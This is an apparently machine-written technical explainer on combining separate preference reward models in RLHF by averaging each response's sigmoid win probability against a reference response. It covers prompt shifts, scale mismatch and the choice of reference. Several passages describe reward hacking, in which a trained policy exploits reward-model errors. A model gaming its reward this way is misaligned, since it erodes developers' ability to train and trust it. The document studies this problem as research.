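# Combining preference reward models by their probability of beating a reference response

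## Why scores from separate reward models cannot simply be added

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called a score, which should be higher the better people would judge the response. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants. A team that wants responses to be both clear and accurate may train one reward model on judgements of clarity and another on judgements of accuracy. Each quality with its own reward model is called a dimension. Training requires one number per response, so the team has to combine the scores.

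The usual way to combine scores from separate reward models is to add them, with a weight for each. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this weighted sum as the common feature of training with several objectives. One of its examples is Kimi k1.5, a language model whose developers put explicit weights on checkable answers, a learned reward model and response length. According to the paper, the shared difficulty is stopping any one component from dominating the training signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the weighted sum "simple but sensitive to scale".

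Scores from separate reward models can be on different scales, and they have no fixed zero. Both problems come from how the models learn, so the training process needs to be explained first.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was most of what developers did to a model after pretraining. It is now one of several stages, including instruction tuning and reinforcement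 learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

For each preference, an annotator (a person or another AI system) gets a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. We call the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻.

In the last step the language model under training goes by the name of policy, written π, and the model from which this step begins is the starting model, π₀. The policy's task is to maximise

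E[r(x, y)] − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the score, E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two agree. The number γ sets the price of moving away.

The penalty is there because the reward model has errors, and a policy that drifts far enough will find them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes the symptom: the score from the reward model used in training goes up while a more reliable reward model rates the responses as worse. The KL penalty limits the drift and leaves the errors where they were, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*

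This objective has a known ideal solution, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/γ).

The policy's odds of choosing one response over another depend exponentially on the difference in their scores. With γ = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and a three-point lead multiplies them by about 20. A reward model that happens to spread its scores widely therefore has a very strong effect on the policy.

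Practitioners mostly approximate this solution with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes small, bounded updates and compares each reward with the expected reward, which a second network called the critic learns to predict. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

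### The Bradley-Terry model

An annotator's choice is a yes or a no, and the reward model has to return a number. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each competitor i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and i beats j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, shows the step from there to scores. Put pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), divide top and bottom by exp(rᵢ), and the probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))). For two responses to a prompt,

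P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, two points 88, three points 95.

To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the observed choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair this means making the loss

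−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

small. If the chosen response leads by one point the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the loss is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because one shared function r scores every prompt and response, the fitted model can also score pairs that no annotator has seen, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes. A sports league has no need of that, whereas RLHF would be impossible without it.

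*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed for annotators' choices to follow this formula. Every response has a definite true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a rival model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. There is little evidence that these differences follow exactly a logistic distribution, so the formula is a convenient approximation, even where the text below refers to an "exact fit".

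### The alternative, and an example to carry along

The alternative to adding raw scores uses the Bradley-Terry formula a second time. For each prompt, pick a reference response y_ref. For each of the n dimensions, take the score of the new response minus the score of the reference response, pass this score gap through the sigmoid, and average the results:

R(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref)).

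Each term is the predicted probability that the response beats the reference on dimension i. Subtracting the reference's score cancels any constant offset in the reward model. The sigmoid limits the effect of a badly scaled reward model but does not correct its scale.

Now take an invented case. Someone asks a chat assistant why the moon has phases. Response P is a pleasure to read and contains a mistake. Response Q is correct and a little heavy going. Response R will serve as the reference. A clarity model and an accuracy model return these scores:

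| Response | Clarity score | Accuracy score | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | −0.4 | 8.6 |
| Q | 6 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| R (reference) | 5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The raw sum is higher for P, the response with the mistake. Clarity scores are large numbers and accuracy scores are small ones, but this difference does not affect the choice between P and Q. It would matter a great deal in other comparisons.

### The zero point is arbitrary, prompt by prompt

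Let C be any function of the prompt alone, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Every response to a given prompt gets the same bonus, and different prompts may get different bonuses. For any pair in the training data,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + C(x) − r(x, y⁻) − C(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss on a pair depends only on this difference, so it is the same for r′ and r. This holds for every pair, so no amount of preference data can distinguish the two models. The values of C(x), which we call a prompt shift, depend instead on the network's initial weights, its architecture, and any regularities it learned during training.

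Each prompt has its own additive constant because annotators in RLHF normally compare responses to the same prompt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general result that when scores exist that reproduce all the preference odds exactly, they are unique up to an additive constant, provided that comparisons link all the items. Comparisons within a single prompt don't link its responses to those for other prompts, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that annotators could just as well compare responses to different prompts. They suggest this to get cleaner labels, since such pairs differ more in quality on average, but it would also link the prompts and leave a single constant for the whole model.

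The shift does no harm in one large class of cases, where the training algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does. Each response's reward and the group's average both contain C(x), so subtracting the average removes it. This also holds when several shifted reward models are added, because their shifts sum to one constant for that prompt. The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective is unaffected too, because giving every response to a prompt the same bonus cannot make one more attractive than another. The absolute size of the clarity scores in the moon example therefore doesn't matter. If we subtract 5 from all three, P still leads Q by 1.2.

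Problems arise when a method compares scores across prompts. PPO is only partly affected, because its critic can learn which prompts have high rewards and correct for them. Until it does, every response to such a prompt looks better than expected, and training pushes the policy towards all of them, good and bad. Filtering is a clearer case, since a team that keeps every response scoring above 7, or the best tenth of a large mixed pool, will keep too many responses from prompts with a high C(x).

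Fixed weights cannot correct for shifts that vary with the prompt. If model i has weight wᵢ and shift Cᵢ(x), the weighted sum moves by Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ(x), which still depends on the prompt x. For example, two more prompts could each have a response that compares with its rivals exactly as response Q does, with only the shifts differing.

| Prompt | Clarity shift | Accuracy shift | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Sum, weights 1 and 6 |
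|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Another | −6 | +1 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| A third | +2 | +1 | 10.4 | 22.4 |

With equal weights, the three equivalent responses get totals of 7.4, 2.4 and 10.4. Weighting accuracy six times as heavily as clarity gives the first two the same total but makes the mismatch with the third worse. No pair of positive weights makes all three totals equal. The six-to-one ratio also comes from the shifts, not from how much anyone cares about accuracy. Subtracting a fixed number from each model's scores fails too, because the right number changes with the prompt.

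Some ways of combining reward models fail even when comparing responses to a single prompt. Suppose a team rewards each response by its lowest score, so that no dimension is neglected. In the moon example, P gets −0.4 and Q gets 1.4, so Q wins. If we subtract 10 from the clarity model's scores for this prompt, which doesn't change its training loss, P's scores become −1 and −0.4 and Q's become −4 and 1.4. The minimums are now −1 and −4, so P wins. Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem when combining reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They write that medians and minimums are meaningless if the models learn different values of C(x). To fix this, they added a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss, which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note more generally that any non-linear transformation of a Bradley-Terry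 score is sensitive to the shift, so they subtract a reference score before applying one.

Real reward models' scores vary a good deal from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six openly released reward models and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. The reward models therefore scored the responses to many prompts higher overall, a difference that was almost absent from the human ratings.

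C(x) can carry information about response quality, even though the loss function leaves it undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an older dataset in which human ratings do differ between prompts, and had each of the six reward models select the top 30 per cent. The selected responses had mean helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, which removes any shift and leaves every within-prompt ranking intact. The mean rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and in the worst case at least two thirds of the advantage over random selection disappeared. The prompt levels that the subtraction removed had evidently partly tracked quality.

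This drawback of subtracting a reference matters when choosing training data from a mixed pool, which requires judging whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Knowing that questions about the moon tend to get good answers doesn't help a policy choose how to answer the moon question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not run reinforcement learning. In a preliminary comparison, they fine-tuned models on preference data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no difference in the result.

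In principle, reward models trained on ratings do not have this problem. If the training target is a rating h, the loss is (r(x, y) − h)², and adding C(x) to the scores increases it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this anchoring matters by training pairs of otherwise matched models, one with each prompt's average rating in its loss and one without. At the larger size, the model without the averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1 per cent of pairs correct against 75.3, but the responses it picked from the mixed pool had ratings 0.118 points lower. Benchmarks that only compare responses to the same prompt would have ranked it as the better reward model.

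### Scales differ for less obvious reasons

Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero but a fixed scale. The scale is often called arbitrary too, which is false if taken literally. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted odds from e:1 (about 2.7:1) to e²:1 (about 7.4:1). This changes the prediction about how annotators will choose, which can be tested against data. The uniqueness result in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* determines the scores up to an additive constant, with no free multiplier. In any exactly fitted Bradley-Terry model, a one-point gap means that 73 per cent of choices go to the higher-scoring response.

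Two exactly fitted models share a unit, but their scores still cannot simply be added, because the unit measures how predictable the annotators' choices are rather than how much better one response is. Sun and colleagues write the probability that an annotator picks the truly better response as σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in quality and β is the annotator's ability. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. A reward model fitted to these choices recovers the product βΔr but cannot separate the two factors, because careful annotators comparing similar responses can produce the same pattern of labels as careless annotators comparing very different ones.

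Suppose people find clarity easy to judge, with β = 2, and accuracy hard, with β = 0.5, perhaps because they would have to look things up. For a quality difference of one unit on each dimension, annotators pick the clearer response 88 per cent of the time and the more accurate one 62 per cent of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 2 and 0.5. Both reward models match the annotators' choices exactly, but a raw sum counts clarity four times as much as accuracy. The team never chose that ratio, which comes from how easy the two qualities are to judge, although surer judgements may deserve more weight.

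Data cleaning changes agreement too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare the same responses for most prompts. Agreement in the raw preferences was 0.489 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.878 after they kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three diverged or which averaged out as ties. This filtering is sensible if the aim is a reward model that ranks well, but it also removes many of the close comparisons that would have trained the model to keep its score gaps small. A clarity model trained on data cleaned this way and an accuracy model trained on uncleaned data will therefore probably differ in the spread of their scores, even if annotators find the two qualities equally easy to judge.

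All this assumes exact fits, which reward models don't achieve in practice. A reward model usually starts training with scores close together and spreads them as training goes on, so the gaps will be too small if training stops early and too large if it runs too long. They can grow too large because, once the network ranks every training pair correctly, it can always lower the loss further by stretching its scores. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point, 0.13 when it leads by two, and 0.02 when it leads by four. Only contradictory labels, such as those from a second annotator who prefers the other response, could stop this, and in a typical dataset each response appears in a single comparison. A large enough network can therefore memorise the labels and become arbitrarily confident. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data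 only once, to avoid overfitting. That helps, but two teams who do this with different data and learning rates will still end up with different spreads.

Finally, not all reward models are trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. A variant from 2023 subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid, so that a pair an annotator marked as "much better" needs a gap three points larger to reach the same loss. Models trained by rating regression use another unit. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same prompts and responses. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a gap of 1 is one step on a rating scale and doesn't translate directly into odds. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on the responses of a standard benchmark. Part of that range must be prompt shift, since the benchmark covers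 many prompts, and the developers had also extrapolated the model's weights beyond their trained values. Even so, adding the two scores with equal weights would in effect ignore the regression model.

In the moon example, P leads Q by 3 points on clarity and Q leads P by 1.8 on accuracy, so the raw sum favours P by 1.2. With γ = 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of P against Q by about 3.3. P wins because the clarity scores are more widely spread, ranging over 4 points against 1.8 for accuracy. Halving the clarity scores gives P a total of 4.1 and Q 4.4, so the correct response wins. Multiplying the clarity scores by any factor below 0.6 has the same effect.

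Whether to apply such a multiplier depends on facts outside the table. A gap of 3 predicts that 95 per cent of judges would find P clearer than Q. If only 80 per cent of fresh judges do, the gap should have been 1.4, and Q should have had the higher total. A fixed weight can correct a uniform stretch like this, though not a prompt shift, if someone has checked the predictions against real choices. But the same weight then has to both correct the clarity model's overconfidence and express how much the team cares about clarity, and a reader who finds 0.46 in a configuration file cannot separate the two. Accurate scales for both models would still not answer the objection that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues make to raw sums in general, which is that the scores have no upper limit, so enough clarity can outweigh any amount of error.

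## Turning a score into a probability of beating the reference

A win probability, the sigmoid of the score gap between a response and the reference, cannot exceed 1, so there is a limit to the credit a response can earn for being clear. For the moon question, with R as the reference, the two reward models give:

| Response | Clarity gap | Clarity win probability | Accuracy gap | Accuracy win probability |
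|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | 0.982 | −0.8 | 0.310 |
| Q | +1 | 0.731 | +1.0 | 0.731 |
| R (reference) | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

According to these figures, about 98 judges in 100 would find P clearer than R, and about 31 in 100 would find it more accurate. Q should win about 73 comparisons in 100 against R on either quality. The averages are 0.646 for P and 0.731 for Q, so Q, the correct response, now scores higher.

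*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conversion with a single reward model and calls it Preference as Reward. For each prompt, the program samples a response from the policy and, by default, ten reference responses from the starting model. It scores them all, computes the policy response's win probability against each reference, and averages the ten probabilities. The policy receives this average as a reward only at the last token (word or piece of a word) of its response, while the program subtracts the KL penalty at every token.

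### What the subtraction removes

A prompt shift adds the same constant to both scores in a gap, so it cancels, just as it does in the training loss. Each reward model can have its own shift, because each gap uses scores from only one model. If a team retrains its clarity model halfway through a project, it has to score the references again with the new model, because a gap between a new score and an old one would include the difference between the two models' shifts.

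In the earlier example, three equivalent responses had unequal raw totals, and fixed weights could not correct this. Now all three get 0.731 on both clarity and accuracy, because the reference response to each prompt has the same shift as the response it is compared with.

A single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability, since training constrains only the differences between scores (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Applying the sigmoid directly to the clarity scores would give 0.9999 for P and 0.998 for Q. If we subtracted 10 from all the clarity scores for this prompt, they would fit any preference data equally well, but these values would become 0.27 and 0.02. Wang and colleagues, in their work on transforming rewards, point out an exception. If annotators label single responses as good or bad, the reward model learns the log-odds that a response is good,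 so the sigmoid of its score is already a probability. Pairwise data contain no such absolute standard, so the reference has to provide one.

Subtracting the reference's score without applying the sigmoid would still leave P ahead of Q by 1.2, because it shifts every score for the prompt by the same constant.

### What the sigmoid changes

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of two responses on any one dimension. But it changes the gap between their scores, which matters when the policy must trade off one dimension against another, or a higher reward against the KL penalty.

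The sigmoid also satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so swapping the new response and the reference changes a win probability of 0.731 to 0.269. The reference itself always gets 0.5, so 0.5 means "level with the reference" for every prompt and dimension, whereas no raw score has a fixed meaning like this.

Every dimension is now measured as a probability, but equal probabilities on two dimensions can still reflect different amounts of quality. The same improvement wins more comparisons on a dimension that annotators find easy to judge. Averaging win probabilities therefore gives more weight to improvements that annotators would notice more often, which may not be what a team wants.

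Nor does the conversion correct the scale. If someone multiplies all of a reward model's scores by a constant c, the gap becomes c times as large and the win probability becomes σ(c · gap). Here is what happens to the accuracy results:

| Accuracy scores multiplied by | P | Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.480 | 0.525 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.731 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.881 | 0.713 |
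| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the weight of accuracy relative to clarity changes. As c grows, each win probability approaches 0 or 1, so the reward model's output is in effect a binary vote. As c shrinks, all win probabilities move towards 0.5 and the dimension loses its influence. A reward model whose scores are too spread out can therefore contribute at most 1, but the procedure does not correct for one whose scores are too close together.

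Setting the scale takes separate evidence, which has to come from labelled comparisons. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fit a similar scale when they train a language model on mathematics problems. A judge model estimates the probability p that an answer is correct. Before using p as a reward, they replace it with σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the inverse of the sigmoid σ. They fit a and b to 1,024 responses whose correctness they know. For a win probability, logit(p) is the score gap, so a would be the missing scale factor. The constant b should be zero here, since otherwise the response's and the reference's chances of winning would no longer add up to 1.

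### Why gains beyond a clear win earn little

The slope of the sigmoid gives the extra reward for a small increase in the score. Differentiating σ(z) = (1 + exp(−z))⁻¹ gives

σ′(z) = exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z))² = σ(z) · exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)).

The last fraction equals 1 − σ(z). Writing p for the win probability, the slope is therefore p(1 − p).

The curve's slope peaks at 0.25, where p = 0.5, and falls to about 0.02 at p = 0.98 and p = 0.02. The same small improvement in the score therefore raises p less than a tenth as much at either end as it does in the middle. This affects PPO and GRPO even though they don't differentiate through the reward model, because they compare the rewards of sampled responses, and those rewards barely differ where the curve is flat.

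Response P has most to gain on accuracy. One more point of accuracy would take its gap from −0.8 to 0.2 and its win probability from 0.310 to 0.550, a gain of 0.240. One more point of clarity would take the gap from 4 to 5 and the win probability from 0.982 to 0.993, a gain of 0.011. The two improvements would count equally with raw scores, but with win probabilities, correcting the mistake counts about twenty times as much as making an already clear response clearer.

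The flattening also weakens any penalty a developer subtracts from a high score before applying the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues penalise overlong responses in this way. A one-point penalty lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.269 for a response level with the reference, but only from 0.998 to 0.993 for one with a gap of 6. A response that scores far above the reference can therefore be too long and lose almost none of its reward. Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid would avoid this, though the reward could then fall below zero.

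GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation also interferes with the flattening. If all the responses in a group have win probabilities between 0.98 and 0.99, the division makes these tiny differences as large as those in any other group. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a version of GRPO without the division, which keeps the probabilities on their original scale. The division does less harm when the reward averages several dimensions, because it scales them all by the same number. If a group's responses are already excellent in clarity but not in accuracy, differences in clarity still affect the reward much less than differences in accuracy.

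### The case for the logarithm of the win probability

So far the sigmoid is one convenient curve among many that rise and level off. Wang and colleagues looked for a principle that would single out one transformation. They start by asking what training should achieve, and their answer is a model that behaves like the starting model on the occasions when its response is good. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of those responses is

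p(y | x, good) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(good | x, y).

This describes a simple filter. If the starting model produces P and Q a hundred times each, and each copy gets a fresh judge who decides whether it is good, the copies that pass follow the target distribution.

Pairwise data doesn't define a "good" response, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this, called the win probability, is σ(gap). If we filtered on clarity alone, about 98 copies of P and 73 copies of Q would pass, so the filtered model would produce P 1.34 times as often as Q.

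They also let the filter be made stronger or weaker by raising p(good | x, y) to the power 1/γ. Setting γ = 1/2 is like asking two judges independently and keeping only the responses that both approve, which would leave about 96 copies of P and 53 of Q.

It remains to find a reward that leads to this target. Call the reward u. The ideal solution of KL-penalised training multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(u/γ), while the target multiplies them by p(good | x, y)^(1/γ). The two agree if

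exp(u/γ) = p(good | x, y)^(1/γ), which gives u = log p(good | x, y) = log σ(gap).

This is Theorem 1 of the paper. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that training reaches the ideal solution. The first assumption is stronger than it may look. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives the example of judges who prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they must then prefer A to C 77.8 per cent of the time, but real judges may not.

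Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to score gaps of logit(0.99) = 4.60 and logit(0.999) = 6.91. If the reward is the raw score and γ = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by exp(6.91 − 4.60), or about 10. If the reward is log σ(gap) instead, it multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

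A tenfold shift is hard to defend when both responses are almost certain to beat the reference. The reward model may also have little evidence for telling them apart. On average, the weaker response would lose to the reference once in a hundred comparisons and the stronger one once in a thousand. Even the weaker response would have a 37 per cent chance of winning a hundred comparisons in a row. Ordinary preference datasets don't compare a response a hundred times, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other responses.

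### Using the win probability itself

The Preference as Reward method uses σ(gap) without the logarithm. This makes hardly any difference in the example just given, where exp(0.999 − 0.99) is also about 1.01, because log p and p − 1 are nearly equal when p is close to 1. The two rewards differ much more for bad responses. With win probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the logarithm makes the better response ten times as attractive relative to the other, while the plain win probability again gives a factor of about 1.01.

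The slope of log σ(z) is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p, where p = σ(z) is the win probability. This is close to 1 when a response is very unlikely to beat the reference, so for bad responses the logarithm changes almost as fast as the raw score. It levels off only above the reference, while the sigmoid levels off on both sides. The logarithm also has no lower limit, and it falls to −6.9 at a win probability of 0.001. Fu and colleagues want limits in both directions, mainly to help PPO's critic, which has trouble learning to predict rewards that can become very large.

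Preference as Reward has its own justification, which does not go through Bayes' rule. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study a family of objectives of the form

E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this has the same solution as ordinary RLHF with raw scores. If Ψ leaves the probability as it is, the first term is the expected win rate, the share of comparisons that the policy would win. The reward for a single response is then its probability of beating the comparison distribution. With one fixed reference per prompt this is σ(gap), and with several sampled references it is approximately the average that Fu and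 colleagues compute.

Three improvements in win probability show how differently the rewards treat the same progress:

| Improvement in win probability | Gain in raw score | Gain in log σ(gap) | Gain in σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With raw scores, raising the win probability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the reward about six times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60, though it wins slightly fewer additional comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this criticism of the logit in general, and add that the logit can make the KL penalty useless. Suppose judges prefer one response to another 80 per cent of the time, but the dataset has only three comparisons of the pair. The better response has a 51 per cent chance of winning all three. If it does, an exact fit would put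 the scores infinitely far apart, and the ideal policy would never produce the other response, however strong the KL penalty. In practice, reward models' scores stay finite, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard as one reason RLHF works as well as it does. With the plain win probability, the same sampling accident raises the estimate from 0.8 to 1, an error of 0.2.

The KL derivation of Wang and colleagues therefore supports log σ(gap) rather than σ(gap). Using the plain win probability p as the reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(p/γ), which does not give the distribution of responses that pass a judge's filter. With γ = 1, a response certain to lose would keep more than a third of its original odds relative to one certain to win, whereas the filter would remove it. Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that calibration makes KL-penalised training a principled Bayesian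 update, but their reward is the probability itself. By this derivation, they would need its logarithm to condition on the answer being correct.

σ(gap) is the right reward for a different aim. Among all policies equally far from the starting model in KL divergence, the one that training on σ(gap) ideally produces has the highest expected win rate against the reference. This follows directly from the objective, which is the win rate minus a price for distance. A policy trained on log σ(gap) would give up some of that win rate to have fewer responses that are almost sure to lose. For a medical assistant, say, that might be a good bargain.

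The preference data can't determine which aim is better. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation of a language model that respects both the judges' preferences and how often the model produces each response must be an average of h(p), where p is a win probability and h is an increasing function. Raw scores, log σ(gap) and σ(gap) all qualify, with h as the logit, the logarithm and the identity respectively. They also show that under the Bradley-Terry model, if there is no KL penalty, the best solution for all such objectives is to always give the response with the highest score. So for a single reward model, the choice of h matters because the policy can move only a limited distance from where it started, or because training stops early.

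That distance depends on the KL coefficient γ, and the factors of 10 and 1.01 assume γ = 1. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.005. With that value, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by about 6 when σ(gap) rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and by nearly 500 million when it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With raw scores, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply the odds by a number with about 200 digits. No real training run gets near these ideal policies, but they show that a bounded reward, though it changes which improvements the policy makes first, does not by itself keep the policy close to the starting model.

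The flat lower end of the sigmoid could still be a problem, because if nearly all of a policy's responses lost badly, they would get almost the same reward. Fu and colleagues avoid this at the start of training by sampling their references from the starting model, so that the first score gaps are around zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

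## Choosing the reference response

How good a win probability of 0.7 is depends on the reference. The formula accepts any response to the same prompt, which leaves a team with several options:

| Reference | What the win probability estimates |
|---|---|
| A canned refusal | The chance that judges find the response more harmless than no answer at all |
| One sample from the starting model | The chance of improving on one particular earlier attempt |
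| Several samples from the starting model | The share of the starting model's attempts that the response would beat |
| A high percentile of sampled scores | The chance of beating one of the starting model's better attempts |
| A human-written answer | The chance of beating a person |
| A response from the policy during training | The chance of improving on what the policy writes now |

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid reward, used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference when they trained for harmlessness alone. A refusal does no harm, so a response that judges find equally harmless is good enough. Refusals would be useless as a reference for helpfulness, because nearly any real attempt to answer is more helpful.

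A human-written reference doesn't depend on any model, but someone has to write one for every training prompt. The reward model may also score it badly. Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference at a level where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. They trained their own reward models on pairs of responses written by language models, so human-written answers would have fallen outside the training data.

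### Estimating a high percentile

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues wanted a reference that counts as a good response and that the policy can still reach. They found the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores to be a good default. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained two further models to predict these two numbers for a given prompt. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, every percentile has the form

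r_ref(x) = m(x) + s · d(x),

where m(x) is the predicted mean, d(x) is the predicted standard deviation, and s is a constant that depends on the percentile. It is 0 for the median, about 0.7 for the 75th percentile and 1.04 for the 85th. With a predicted mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2, the 85th percentile is 7.1. The reference is now only a score, with no text behind it, but the score gap needs nothing more.

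A team could also estimate the percentile directly from the 64 scores, by taking roughly the tenth highest. But the prediction models work for new prompts without further sampling, and the team can try another percentile by changing s. Their drawback is that the normal distribution may fit badly. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses score 5 and four garbled ones score −15. The 85th percentile is 5, but the formula gives about 8.8, higher than any of the responses scored.

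The same percentile is also harder for an average response to beat when the scores are more spread out. With a standard deviation of 2, an average response from the starting model is 2.1 points below the 85th percentile and has a win probability of 0.11. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is half a point below and has a win probability of 0.37.

### References that are too weak or too strong

In the moon example, P has an accuracy score of −0.4 and Q has 1.4. Here is what happens to the reward for being correct as the reference's accuracy score changes:

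| Reference's accuracy score | P's win probability | Q's win probability | Q's lead in σ(gap) | Q's lead in log σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (very weak) | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 (response R) | 0.310 | 0.731 | 0.421 | 0.858 |
| 6 (very strong) | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.792 |

Both responses are almost sure to beat the weak reference and almost sure to lose to the strong one, so in either case the plain win probability gives Q almost no credit for being right. The log-sigmoid has this problem only with the weak reference. With the strong one, it gives Q a lead of nearly the full 1.8 points that separate the raw scores. The logarithm no longer serves its purpose there, because the result is nearly the raw score plus a constant, but the policy can still learn from the difference.

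This partly explains why different teams chose different references. A high-percentile reference suits the log-sigmoid, which flattens above the reference. With the plain win probability, the same reference would put many responses from early in training on the flat lower part of the curve. Fu and colleagues, who use the plain win probability, instead compare the policy's responses with ordinary samples from the starting model.

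Fu and colleagues also tried a curve that has much the same effect as a reference that is too strong. They shifted the sigmoid three points to the right and made it three times as steep, σ(3(z − 3)), so a response that scores the same as the reference gets about 0.0001 instead of 0.5. Win rates were lower early in training, and reward hacking followed later. One would expect the slow start with a reference that is too strong, but the later hacking may have more to do with the steepness, which they changed at the same time.

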